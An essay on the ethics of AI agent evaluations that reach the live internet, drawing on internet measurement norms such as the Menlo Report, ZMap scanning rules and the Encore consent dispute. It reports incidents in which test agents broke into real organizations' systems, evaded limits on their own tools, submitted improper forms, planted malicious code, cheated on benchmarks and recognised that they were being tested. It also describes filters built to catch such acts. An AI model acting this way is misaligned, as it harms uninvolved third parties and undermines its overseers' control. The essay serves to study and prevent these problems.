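# Research ethics for AI agents that act on the live internet

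## What internet measurement researchers expect of one another

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to work towards a goal over many steps. A shop owner might ask one to find out why her website loads slowly, and the agent would open pages, run commands and change files until it had an answer. On the live internet, the public network with real systems and people on it, some of an agent's requests, code and messages reach people who never agreed to deal with it. Research ethics for AI agents concerns what the people who run an agent owe those third parties.

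Many of the hard cases come from testing. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, often with some safeguards switched off. For example, a developer might give an agent ten programs with known flaws and count how many it exploits. Evaluators of hacking skill often use capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the solver must break into a practice system to find a hidden string, such as a line of text behind a login page with a planted weakness. A cyber range is a larger, simulated network for security exercises. An evaluator might set up a mock company with a mail server, staff laptops and a payroll database, and tell the agent to reach the payroll database. These targets are meant to be attacked. Problems arise when the agent can also reach a real system through an outside connection, which the task may need or somebody may have left open.

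Internet measurement researchers have long experience of sending traffic to other people's systems and recording the replies, a practice called active measurement. It is the closest precedent for an evaluator whose agent may touch outside systems. A team might, for example, send a single connection request to every public internet address to count the web servers. Researchers don't ask permission beforehand from the operators, who run the networks, servers and websites that receive the traffic, and many operators never notice. Measurement researchers have written down part of what they expect of one another when they do this, and they pass on the rest by word of mouth.

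### From medical experiments to networks

The written expectations originated in medicine. In 1972 the American public learned that doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had for decades withheld treatment from poor Black men with syphilis to study how the disease progressed. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which created a commission to address research ethics. The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles for research on human beings: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally trace how US federal agencies then turned those principles into regulation in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (2013), first in 1981 and more widely in 1991 as the Common Rule. The regulation requires institutions that receive federal money to submit research on human subjects to an ethics review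 board.

Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. A scan of routers yields only addresses and replies, so review boards have often exempted such work as having no human subject. But people depend on the routers, so Kenneally and Dittrich (2012) proposed in *The Menlo Report* that the test should be whether the research could harm humans, even if none are its subjects. Their examples of things a researcher might disturb include implanted medical devices and the controllers of critical infrastructure.

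The document came out of sixteen months of meetings funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. In *Ethics governance development*, Finn and Shilton (2023) describe the group behind it as computer scientists, government funders and lawyers. The listed participants came from universities, research institutes, the department itself and a digital-rights organization, and none came from an internet provider or hosting company. The document is guidance for researchers and recommends no particular means of enforcement.

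*The Menlo Report* keeps the three Belmont principles and adds a fourth. One of the three, respect for persons, mostly means informed consent in a clinic. The researcher explains the study, and the subject understands it, agrees freely, and can leave later without penalty. Someone scanning networks can rarely meet any of these conditions. Bailey and colleagues note that the researcher would have to work out who should consent, find a way to reach them, and explain in lay terms the risks that most software hides behind a friendly interface. Review boards can waive consent under set conditions. The principle still covers people who are not targets of the research but are affected by it, so a researcher who scans a router has obligations to the household behind it as well as to the company that runs it.

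Beneficence requires researchers to systematically weigh probable harm against probable benefit for everyone with a stake, but not to eliminate all risk. Kenneally and Dittrich describe a team that runs live malicious software to study the criminals who control it, knowing that the software might escape and infect other machines. A board would compare that risk with the infections and crashes people already encounter every day, and with the value of understanding the malware. Researchers planning a scan would need to consider what an unexpected packet could do to the oldest device in the address range. They would also need a checklist and a list of people to call in case their estimate proves wrong.

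Justice is about who carries the burden of research. The Menlo Report's version warns against choosing a population because it is convenient, which would rule out, for example, testing a risky probe on certain networks because their administrators seldom complain. Justice also applies to publication, since a list of vulnerable machines may help attackers, who tend to move faster, before it helps the owners.

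The added principle, respect for law and public interest, has two parts. Researchers should find out which laws and contracts apply to their work, which is hard when a scan crosses dozens of jurisdictions in an hour. They should also be open about purpose, method and risk, and answer for what they do. Where laws conflict with each other or with the public interest, *The Menlo Report* allows researchers to act on an ethically defensible justification if they accept the consequences.

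All four reflect how quickly a network experiment can do harm. Bailey and colleagues observe that in a drug trial, someone has to prepare each needle and the drug takes time to work, so the team can spot a problem and stop long before the last patient is treated. A network experiment can reach millions of devices in seconds. Any harm may be done before anyone has read the first complaint, and the researcher may have no way to see that a person was affected.

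### Harm at one remove

Committees at networking conferences also argued over submissions without agreeing on what counted as acceptable. Partridge and Allman, in *Addressing Ethical Considerations in Network Measurement Papers*, attribute the difficulty to the way measurement harms people. The field studies systems, so any effect on a person is a side effect. The experiment usually only makes harm possible, and something else must also happen before anyone is hurt. For example, probes that clog a link for ten seconds may harm nobody, or they may block an emergency call.

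They decline to define harm but offer two reference points. One ping, the smallest "are you there?" message a machine can send, does slight harm at most, although they note that some recipients complain even about pings. A persistent stream of probes at a high rate can amount to an attack. For cases in between, both thought a burst of heavy traffic could be short enough to be harmless, but they could not agree on how short.

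Internet measurement researchers want every measurement paper to include a short ethics section that answers set questions. Could collecting the data reasonably be expected to cause tangible harm to any person's well-being, and if so, what did the researchers do about it? Can the data, with current techniques, reveal private information about individuals, and if so, how do the researchers protect it? The second question can be hard to answer because technical records may reveal private information indirectly. For example, the gaps between encrypted packets can give clues to the password somebody was typing. Partridge and Allman later extended the list to four, adding a question about data that other people collected and an open question for anything else. They prescribe no remedies, but hope that a common standard will emerge once enough answers are published. They do not accept a review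 board's approval as a substitute for the judgement of people who know networks.

Internet measurement researchers deliberately define harm narrowly. Wasted bandwidth and stressed equipment count only when they cause tangible harm to a person. An administrator who spends an afternoon investigating a scan she mistakes for an attack is a borderline case, but people who run large scans have tended to take such cases more seriously than the definition requires.

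### Rules for scanning, and a census that broke one

In 2013 a team at the University of Michigan released ZMap, a free program that can check one type of service on every public address of the older internet protocol, IPv4, in under 45 minutes. Comparable surveys a few years earlier had taken about three months. ZMap's developers saw that they were putting internet-wide scans within reach of anyone with a fast connection, and they published seven recommendations along with the tool:

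- Coordinate closely with the local network administrators, who will have to handle inquiries.
- Check that the scan will not overwhelm the local network or its upstream provider.
- Signal that the scan is benign, in a web page and in the domain-name entries of the source addresses.
- Explain the purpose and scope of the scan in all communications.
- Provide a simple way to opt out, and honour requests promptly.
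- Scan no more widely or often than the research needs.
- Spread the traffic over time or over several source addresses where feasible.

They added that researchers should not exploit vulnerabilities or enter protected systems. Their own experience suggests what response researchers can expect when they scan considerately. Over a year of about 200 scans, they heard from 145 recipients and excluded the networks of 91 organizations and individuals. Most replies were civil, but 15 were hostile, and two recipients retaliated with floods of traffic.

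The remark about protected systems was not included in the list of seven, presumably because it seemed too obvious. Yet in 2012 an anonymous group had scanned the entire IPv4 internet from other people's equipment. The group found many home routers and set-top boxes that accepted a default password or none, logged in to them, and installed a small scanning program on about 420,000. Its write-up, Carna Botnet's *Internet Census 2012*, has a section headed "Be Nice". The program ran at the lowest priority, kept to about ten addresses a second on each device, and was gone after the next reboot. It came with a text file that explained the project and gave a contact address. The group skipped rare kinds of device for fear of disturbing industrial controls, and ignored the traffic that passed through the machines.

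The census compares well with much ordinary scanning on load, identification and restraint. However, its operators had no permission from the owners of the devices they entered, and once inside they kept facing new decisions. When they discovered a malicious program called Aidra spreading through the same devices, they switched off the remote-login service on machines they controlled to keep it out, reasoning that this would do less damage than Aidra would. *Carna Botnet Scans*, by CAIDA, a measurement centre at the University of California San Diego, confirmed that the census took place by finding a matching rise in probes to a block of unused addresses that CAIDA monitors. It also found an error that could affect about 3% of the probe and port-scan logs, and left open the ethical questions about using the data. An AI agent could likewise keep its traffic low and leave a courteous note,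 yet still be inside a system it had no permission to enter.

### How the norms work in practice

Published rules are poor evidence of what people do. For *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement*, Amin, Athar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 of the 26 researchers in one measurement group in the EU, from master's students to experienced staff, for 45 to 60 minutes each. The interviewers transcribed the conversations, labelled passages by topic and sorted the labels into themes, without fixing a theory in advance. All the participants volunteered and they share colleagues and mentors, so the study gives good evidence of how norms operate inside a group but cannot show how common the habits are elsewhere.

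Nobody in the group thought individual consent was possible at internet scale. One researcher who had scanned the whole internet worked out that he would have had to write to the administrators of some 60,000 networks and wait years for the replies. Instead of seeking consent, the researchers slow their measurements and make themselves easy to find.

Almost all researchers who do active measurement limit how fast they send probes, but they have no formula for choosing the rate. One chose a rate below the figure in the ZMap paper. Another tried different intervals until he arrived at what he called "a rule by thumb". He sent to roughly one block of addresses per second, which he considered very gentle, and still received requests to slow down. Caution has not prevented accidents. One scan sent probes to about a million addresses that all led to a single misconfigured router, and everyone behind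 that router lost their connection. A doctoral student's first active measurement knocked out his own institute's routing.

To let people opt out, the researchers put a web page with contact details on the scanning machine, and set up domain-name and registry entries that point to the same contacts. One participant promises to answer emails within 24 hours, another watches the inbox over weekends and Christmas, and a third has learned never to start a scan on a weekend because nobody at the scanned networks will be there if something breaks. Amin and colleagues count this work as hidden labour, and some of it is unpleasant. Administrators get angry, and one participant had to explain *The Menlo Report* at length to a man who had never heard of it, perhaps because researchers drew it up mostly among themselves.

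The opt-out system works only if recipients can tell that they have been scanned. One interviewee described an operator who keeps rebooting a mail server that stops responding, without ever suspecting a scan. Such a person will never write to the contact address. The 145 replies to ZMap's developers therefore came only from people who noticed the scans and cared enough to write, and the number of people harmed could be higher by an unknown amount.

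Most participants learned these norms from supervisors, the ethics sections of good papers and the documentation of their tools, rather than from a rulebook. One remarked that best practice is "not written down anywhere". Amin and colleagues call it craft knowledge, which people acquire through experience and trial and error and pass on to the next generation. It adapts well to new situations but depends heavily on the mentor, and one participant worried about simply absorbing a supervisor's views. An evaluation team at an AI company that includes nobody from this tradition could follow every item on ZMap's list and still make a mistake the list doesn't cover, such as launching on a Friday evening.

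For *Understanding the Ethical Frameworks of Internet Measurement Studies*, Pauley and McDaniel read ten measurement papers from the preceding five years, all from venues that ask for ethical considerations. They also compared the calls for papers of major security and measurement conferences, which differ widely in what they ask of authors. Nearly all the calls mention review boards, but few warn about indirect or unforeseen effects. The papers shared some practices, and all ten anonymized their published results to some extent, but Pauley and McDaniel found no cohesive set of norms for the field.

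Seven of the ten papers study other people's scans, mostly by waiting at an address and recording what arrives, so the review has less evidence about research that sends traffic out. That evidence suggests to Pauley and McDaniel that studies that could send traffic to uninvolved parties are held to a much stricter standard than those that only receive it. One team set up a decoy meant to look useful to people who launch denial-of-service attacks, which knock a target offline with floods of traffic, and took careful steps to ensure that the decoy could never strengthen a real attack. Pauley and McDaniel also propose a rough test, that a research system is less likely to do damage if it behaves as some legitimate service might, even a malfunctioning one. They point out that their sample contains only accepted papers, so it can't show what reviewers considered unacceptable, and they would like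 conferences to publish anonymized accounts of rejections.

The two studies are compatible. A single group can have firm habits, passed down and constantly corrected by experience, even though the field has no agreed written guidelines that an outsider could apply.

### Actions that can be listed beforehand

A plan for a ZMap scan is short and lists the kind of packet, the service, the addresses to include and exclude, the rate and the start time. A colleague or a board member with the right training can read it and know everything the program will do. They cannot predict all of its effects, as the misconfigured router showed, but the researcher in that case knew exactly what he had sent and could stop sending it.

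The ethical norms of internet measurement depend on researchers knowing in advance what their programs will do. To answer Partridge and Allman's first question, whether harm is reasonably to be expected, a researcher needs to know what the experiment will do to other people's machines. Testing a program in the lab first makes sense because it will do the same thing on the live internet. A contact page can state the purpose of the traffic because the researcher decides the purpose of every packet before sending it.

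An agent's evaluator starts with a goal and a set of tools. The agent picks each action after seeing the result of the last one. A run is one attempt by one agent, and two runs of the same task can involve different actions. The agent may send a request to a search engine, then to a stranger's server that the search turned up, then write code to get past an obstacle the evaluator did not know about. No one can give a reviewer a full list of these actions in advance, because the agent chooses them during the run.

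Measurement researchers have come close to this situation a few times. One researcher whom Amin and colleagues interviewed had put a deliberately vulnerable system online to study attackers. A botnet drew it into a larger scheme, and data from unwitting users began to flow through the experiment. The researcher threw the data away. In that case criminals caused the surprise by finding a use for a passive target, but an agent can itself act unexpectedly. Before launch, the evaluator can write down only which tools the agent has, which systems it can reach and how much it may send.

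## Deciding whether a test needs the live internet

An evaluator's strongest control over an agent is limiting what it can reach, so planning starts with whether the test needs the live internet at all. A team testing whether an agent can book a restaurant table could have it book at real restaurants, but each test booking might make a restaurant lose a paying customer. The team could instead build an imitation restaurant website, but it would learn less. There are also several options between these two.

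### Six levels of exposure

A sealed range exposes outsiders least. For example, a team can build a mock restaurant site with its own booking system and disconnect the test machine from the internet. The team can then repeat the test under identical conditions without the agent contacting a real restaurant. However, the agent meets only the difficulties that the team thought to include, and the range may turn out not to be sealed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps most of its cybersecurity evaluations offline, but its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how agents in supposedly offline exercises broke into the systems of three real organizations through a connection nobody had noticed. The evaluators had told the agents that they were in a simulation, so the agents had reason to treat any system they found as part of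 the exercise.

With a stored copy of the web, the agent reads pages the team saved earlier from real sites. It has to cope with real menus, wrong opening hours and reviews that contradict each other. But a saved page can't confirm a booking, and the copy gets older every day. Downloading the pages burdens the restaurants only slightly, and only once, but the team has to protect any personal information it collected. A stored copy also lets evaluators remove pages that give away the answers, which they cannot do on the live web. Blockchain News (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognized a browsing test, then found and decrypted the answers online.

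Read-only access lets the agent fetch current pages but not submit anything. It can check whether a restaurant is open tonight but can't book a table. Reading can still have effects outside the test, because some websites change a record when a visitor opens a link, and the address an agent requests can carry information out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run into this problem in its own work. AISI warns that an agent might put sensitive information in its requests to outside services, either through its own reasoning or because of a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in text the agent reads.

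With an allowlist, the evaluator names the sites that an agent may contact and blocks the rest. If the list contains one booking platform, the agent can carry out the whole task on a real service, but the people who use that platform are still exposed to the agent's actions. Evaluators of hacking skill have a harder choice, because their agents often need to download software from public code sites, where anyone can also post. In 2026, agents under test at both Anthropic and AISI put malicious code on such sites. A private mirror that allows only downloads would supply the software without giving the agent a way to reach the public.

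Evaluators can also ask the owners of live systems to take part. A restaurant might agree to receive test bookings on Monday afternoons, and its staff could report which of the agent's messages confused them. The test then includes real software and real people's reactions. AISI was both evaluator and owner when its engineers had frontier models search the institute's own research platform for misconfigurations. These tests can still affect people who haven't agreed to take part. The restaurant's booking system, for example, may send text messages to other diners.

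With open access, the agent can contact anyone. Only open access fully shows what an agent does when nothing limits its reach, and in hacking tests it matches the conditions of a real attack. AISI explained in its *Incident Report* (2026) that it allowed internet access in its cyber tests because a capable human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. Open access also makes the risk broad, because the agent's choices determine who is affected and the evaluator may learn of those choices only afterwards.

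The team should decide what it wants to learn, then choose the test that can answer that question with the least exposure to the live internet. A mock website is enough to find out whether an agent can fill in a booking form. The team needs a person to test how the agent responds when a restaurant host says the kitchen closes early, but it can hire someone to play the host. Few questions require involving people who don't know about the test, and the tests that do involve them are the hardest to justify.

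### What a sealed test can miss

When a model completes a task, evaluators know that it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound on capability, and notes that statistical predictions from test results hold for tasks drawn from the same set. If an agent breaks into six of ten mock companies, the evaluator can estimate how it would do against an eleventh from the same designer. That estimate may not hold for a real company, which has equipment that nobody remembers installing and staff who notice odd behaviour. The agent might do worse there, or better, since the live internet offers it more tools and more people to trick.

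Agents may also behave differently when they realize they are being tested. AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, on its research platform. AISI found that, despite its initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and concluded that it was being evaluated. AISI regards this as a threat to the validity of experiments, because such an agent may no longer act as it would in ordinary use. It might behave better than usual because it suspects it is being watched, or it might break rules it would otherwise keep because it takes its surroundings for a puzzle without consequences.

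Sealed tests can still reveal a good deal about misconduct. In September 2026 AISI reported on simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on. It did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. That comparison is useful to a developer even if the exact rate would differ on the live internet, and obtaining it put no outsiders at risk.

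Live access can make a measurement better or worse. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, point out that agents in evaluations can use their tools to cheat. The centre's parent agency, the standards body NIST, cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made common benchmarks impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. For measurement purposes, NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates what the evaluator intended, even if the model broke no explicit rule. On the live internet, cheating can also be an intrusion. If an agent takes the hidden string from a stranger's server instead of solving the exercise, it wrongs the stranger, and the evaluator learns little about the skill under test.

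### Two institutions change their rules

In late July 2026, agents in AISI's open-access testing acted against real people and organizations outside their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and made changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cybersecurity agency. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing. It had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. Some of the July runs contained a design mistake that led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task. After the incident, AISI said it would add checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

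Internet access used to be standard in AISI's cyber tests, but a team there must now justify it. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Other evaluators could easily make the same mistake. Access that was sensible for a model that could barely use a browser may be reckless for its successor, so evaluators should reconsider the decision for each new model.

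Anthropic also paused evaluations in July. Before restarting, it built an automated filter that checks for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. The filter blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*).

On 9 October, Anthropic published a further review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of misconduct by Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its own page-fetching tool. Two of the four could happen with read-only access. Some cases involved the websites of US federal, state and local agencies,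 and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considered the cases significantly less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July and September, and judged their real-world impact minimal.

Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic had cut live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), access will stay off until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents.

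This misconduct is modest in scale, which is a good argument for cutting the internet connection completely. A filter can look for signs of a break-in, but an improper form looks much like a proper one, and the person who receives it may have to act on it. Whether the agent should have sent the form depends on whether its contents are true and who asked the agent to send it. With the connection cut, neither the agent nor a filter has to make that judgement.

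The drawback is that Anthropic's customers will connect the same models to the live web, where the models will encounter real forms and paywalls. If evaluators can't observe the models there, a customer or a stranger may be the first to discover the next kind of misconduct. The reported shut-off applies to evaluations, so it would not by itself prevent similar conduct in Anthropic's internal use of Claude, which the October review also covered.

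AISI has a stronger reason to keep some live access, because it wants to know what an attacker could do with a model, and attackers have the internet. If sealed tests underestimate that capability, the government may prepare for a weaker attack than it will face. But AISI's approach protects outsiders only if the new controls catch a bad action in time, and AISI describes the work so far as a first phase.

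Anthropic's rule seems the better default for most tests, because a developer can imitate forms and paywalls well enough on mock sites. AISI's approach suits the fewer tests of what a real attacker could achieve, provided the team has first looked for a target that would consent.

### Estimating the chance of an incident

A team that does want live access will be asked how likely an incident is. In AISI's July results, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%) of the institute's security challenge, which it ran with seven models. The rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine incidents in 43 runs (21%) for the company's own Mythos 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the remaining incident, in 35 runs (3%), and the other five models had none in 44 runs combined.

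Anthropic's July review found six such runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times as high, but the two organizations counted different things.

| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Runs counted | All 122 runs of one exercise | 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access |
| Internet access | Open on purpose | Open by mistake in some runs |
| What counted as an incident | Unsanctioned action against real people or organizations, successful or not | Unauthorized access to a real organization's systems |
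| Method of review | Automated scanning and expert reading | Search by an AI agent |

The number of runs in which an agent could actually reach strangers makes the most difference. At AISI, evaluators had deliberately enabled access. Anthropic's total includes runs in which access was possible, but its review does not give the number in which a connection was open. If only 1,000 runs had an open connection, the rate among them would be 0.6%, not 0.004%.

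Anthropic's search was also incomplete. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, in which the company later found a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these and found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring about what else might have happened, but dividing four incidents by 481 million would give a misleading rate, because most of the added transcripts provide no evidence of how an agent behaves when it can reach other people's servers.

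Suppose a team plans 50 more runs under conditions like AISI's and assumes an 8.2% chance of an incident in each. It should expect about four incidents. The chance of no incidents across all 50 runs is 0.918⁵⁰, or about 1.4%, so the chance of at least one is about 98.6%. Even at GPT-5.6 Sol's lower rate of one in 35, that chance is about 77%.

A clean record is weak evidence that incidents are rare unless it covers many runs. By the rule of three, if *n* independent runs produce no incidents, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* and is lower still at higher rates. The five models with no incidents at AISI had only 44 runs in total, so even if all five shared the same rate, it could be nearly 7%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team would need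 about 30,000 clean runs, and it would have to start again with each new model.

Both calculations treat runs as independent, but the runs in these incidents were not. Four of Anthropic's six runs involved the same organization, because a fictional target shared its name with a real website. At AISI, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Runs can also share a flawed prompt or an open connection.

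In an extreme case, the team's 50 runs would come in five batches of ten, with all the runs in a batch behaving alike. The chance of at least one incident would drop from 98.6% to 35%, because there would be only five independent chances for one to occur. But incidents would arrive ten at a time, so the expected number would still be about four. Dependence also weakens the evidence from a clean record. If 30,000 clean runs come in groups of 100 that behave alike, they amount to 300 independent trials, and the team can rule out only rates above 1 in 100.

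Collecting 30,000 runs on the live internet would raise an ethical problem. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the team should expect to cause about three incidents involving outsiders while trying to show that incidents are rare. The team could do the runs in a sealed range instead, but then the result would apply only to the sealed range.

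## Working out who could be harmed and whose consent counts

If a team still wants live access after estimating the chance of an incident, it should list who could be harmed, how, and which of them have agreed to the risk.

### Listing the people affected

Researchers can start by tracing who the agent's actions affect. Suppose a team has an agent book tables at real restaurants. The agent contacts a restaurant's website, which runs on a rented machine and holds the names and phone numbers of other diners. If the agent gets stuck, it may post a question on a forum, where a volunteer moderator has to read it. The agent may also confuse the restaurant with one of the same name in a different city.

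| Who | How an agent might affect them | What they could suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the target site | Sends requests and fills in forms | A crash, lost bookings, a bill for extra traffic |
| The site's users | Reads or changes stored records | Leaked details, a cancelled reservation |
| Hosting companies and domain registries | Sends traffic that looks like an attack, or opens accounts | Complaints to answer, accounts to investigate |
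| Moderators and software maintainers | Posts questions, bug reports or code | Hours of reading, malicious code in a project |
| Bystanders | Mistakes them for the target, or works through their equipment | A break-in, or blame for what the agent did |

Bystanders are the hardest to list because they have no connection with the task. The organization that Claude attacked because of its name was one. Maintainers are easy to forget because their machines may suffer no harm. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes how the volunteers behind cURL, a networking tool used on billions of devices, stopped paying for security reports in early 2026 after AI-generated ones overwhelmed them. About 15% of reports had been valid over the long term, but only 5% were valid in 2025.

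For the last column, a team can borrow a checklist of harms to users from *Considerations for Performing Safe Measurement on the Internet* (Learmonth, Knodel and Grover, 2026). It includes loss of privacy, poorly protected data, unwanted traffic, tampering with traffic, impersonation, legal trouble, loss of service, corrupted data and emotional trauma. Impersonation is fairly unusual in measurement, but it deserves more attention with agents because an agent can easily sign an email with an invented name.

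Learmonth and colleagues wrote the document for the Internet Research Task Force, which studies long-term questions about the internet alongside the body that sets its technical standards. In June 2026 the document was still a draft, and its fourteenth version, dated 25 January, was due to expire on 29 July. Even if the task force published it in the numbered series for finished documents, called RFCs, it would be advice rather than a standard.

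### Three kinds of consent

Learmonth and colleagues argue that people are best placed to weigh risks and benefits for themselves, so researchers should obtain their consent. They describe three ways to do so, starting with the most transparent.

Informed consent means that people agree voluntarily after the researcher tells them who is asking, what data the study will collect and what could go wrong. Learmonth and colleagues give the example of volunteers who let a researcher use their phones to test which sites a government blocks. Before agreeing, the volunteers need to know that they could face anything from discipline at work to prison. Even if they agree knowing this, the researcher should seriously consider another design.

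Proxy consent comes from someone who knows the users' expectations better than the researcher does, such as an employer or a network operator. A company might let researchers record technical details of the traffic on its office wireless network, if its terms of service allow that. Terms that cover engineering work may not cover an academic study.

Implied consent relies on the researcher's guess about how people would respond if asked. The operator of a popular web server would expect surveys of which encryption versions it supports, but not a flood of simultaneous connections. Implied consent is not enough if the experiment may collect sensitive or identifying information. Where practical, the researcher should check this guess by asking a sample of the people affected.

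In the restaurant example, the owner would expect strangers, and probably programs, to load her menu, but not to book a table for a diner who doesn't exist. The team should therefore ask her before making a fake booking. The booking platform might offer proxy consent for all its restaurants, but it is a poor judge of what they would accept because it doesn't have to turn away a real customer to keep the table free.

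### Why researchers rarely ask everyone

Pauley and McDaniel describe internet measurement as the study of people who "could not conceivably consent". *Where Are the Red Lines?* (Hantke, Roth and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the practical difficulty of reaching people. To recruit website operators for a survey, the researchers emailed the generic webmaster address at 200,000 popular websites. Of these emails, 159,009 bounced. The survey ended with 119 usable responses, about 0.3% of the number of emails that did not bounce.

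A request for permission might get more replies than a survey invitation, but researchers can't treat silence as agreement. Site owners who reply are also likely to be unusually attentive to security, so a study that scanned only their sites would probably make the web look safer than it is.

Researchers limit their traffic and offer an opt-out, as ZMap's developers advised, instead of asking for consent. Hantke and colleagues add that researchers should store as little data as possible, check that each scanned site stays online, and scan from a fixed address that operators can block. They should also look for a safer design. For example, to find out whether one customer of a website can read another's records, a researcher can open two accounts and try to read one account's records from the other.

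This assumes that most people would tolerate the rest of the study if they knew about it. Reviewers in the field's best-known dispute over consent thought most people would not.

### Encore

*Encore* (Burnett and Feamster, 2014) presents a way to measure which websites governments block. Earlier tools depended on people in the censored country to install special software, and few did. Encore uses ordinary web browsers instead. A website owner adds one line of code to a page. When a visitor opens the page, her browser receives a small task, such as fetching the icon of a site that her government may block. The browser then reports to the researchers whether the icon arrived. It permits the request because web pages routinely load images from other sites, and the icon is invisible, so the visitor sees nothing unusual.

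By January 2015, Encore had been running for seven months on pages belonging to at least 17 volunteers. Narayanan and Zevenbergen report in *No Encore for Encore?* that it had collected measurements from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries, including more than 100 measurements from Iran, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Narayanan had advised a master's thesis that used a similar method, and Zevenbergen and an Oxford colleague had been the first to raise certain ethical concerns with the Encore team.

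The visitors were at risk because a censor's records could show that they had requested a banned site, but not that they had never heard of it. Burnett and Feamster themselves warned that such requests may endanger users in repressive countries. Yet the review boards at Georgia Tech and Princeton did not consider Encore human-subjects research. The data arguably described censorship systems rather than individuals, so the visitors fell outside the boards' definition of human subjects. Amin and colleagues found that measurement researchers still complain of review boards that lack the technical knowledge to evaluate their work.

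After the conversations with Zevenbergen and his colleague, the team cut the list of tested sites to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, which browsers often contact during normal browsing. The team made this change before submitting its paper to SIGCOMM, a networking conference, according to *6.2.3 Encore*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*. The program committee accepted the paper in 2015 after heated debate, but took the unprecedented step of placing a statement of its ethical concerns at the top.

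The committee thought most people living under censorship would be unlikely to agree to Encore's measurements, and it worried about repercussions for users in countries without due process. It also rejected the comparison with advertising trackers, which make browsers contact other sites too, because it thought those requests at least notionally reflect what the user intended. Its main concern would have eased if the website owners had obtained informed consent.

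Burnett and Feamster replied that asking for consent was impractical, since they would have to explain difficult technical ideas in many languages. They said Encore would also collect far fewer measurements and lose its advantage over the older tools. They also argued that consent could make users less safe, because a visitor who had agreed could no longer plausibly deny knowing about the request. They added that ordinary browsing already exposes people to similar risks, because users cannot control all the traffic their devices send.

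The last argument works well for Facebook, whose Like button already made browsers contact the company from pages across the web. It is weaker for a banned news site or religious group, where repeated requests might look like support. Narayanan and Zevenbergen also argue that much commercial tracking violates users' expectations, so researchers should not take it as their standard. They doubt that plausible deniability would help a defendant much in a country without independent courts.

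The argument from scale seems to me the weakest of the team's replies, if it is supposed to justify going without consent. By asking for consent, the team would lose some measurements because of the trouble of explaining the study, but it would lose others because people understood the risk and refused, and implied consent is supposed to take account of those refusals.

The website owners could not consent on their visitors' behalf either, because someone who runs a blog in Ohio has little idea how a request for a banned site might affect a reader in Iran.

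Neither side could say how large the danger was. Narayanan and Zevenbergen found little information on whether governments persecute people just for trying to open a blocked page, and they quote a leader of the Tor anonymity project who saw "little reprisal against passive consumers of information". They also credit Encore with real benefits, since knowing how censorship works helps people build tools to get around it. But the visitors carried the risk without knowing it, and the committee reviewed the study only after their browsers had made the requests.

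If an agent breaks into a stranger's server and works from there, anyone who traces the traffic will find the server's owner first.

### What operators say they would accept

The Encore dispute depended on a guess about what people would agree to. Hantke and colleagues asked people directly, though about a different kind of research. They studied server-side scans, in which a program sends requests to many websites to check for a particular behaviour, such as a security flaw. In early 2023 they held 23 interviews with nine legal experts, ten operators and five members of conference ethics committees. They surveyed 119 operators that summer.

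Of the 119 operators, 69 were at least somewhat comfortable with academic researchers scanning their servers, and 39 were at least somewhat uncomfortable. The operators then judged five scenarios.

| What the researcher does | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a database command that makes a vulnerable site pause | 69.7% | 22.7% |
| Looks for private files that a site exposes by mistake | 67.2% | 21.8% |
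| Changes an ID number in a request to see whether another user's data appears | 66.4% | 22.7% |
| Sends invalid requests and accidentally crashes a server | 54.6% | 37.8% |
| Stores a script on a site, where it may run in visitors' browsers and report back | 39.5% | 49.6% |

The least popular scenario is also the closest to Encore, because it uses the browsers of people who came to the site for something else. Operators were also less comfortable with a researcher changing another user's data than viewing it. Only 27.7% remained comfortable when the researcher altered the data.

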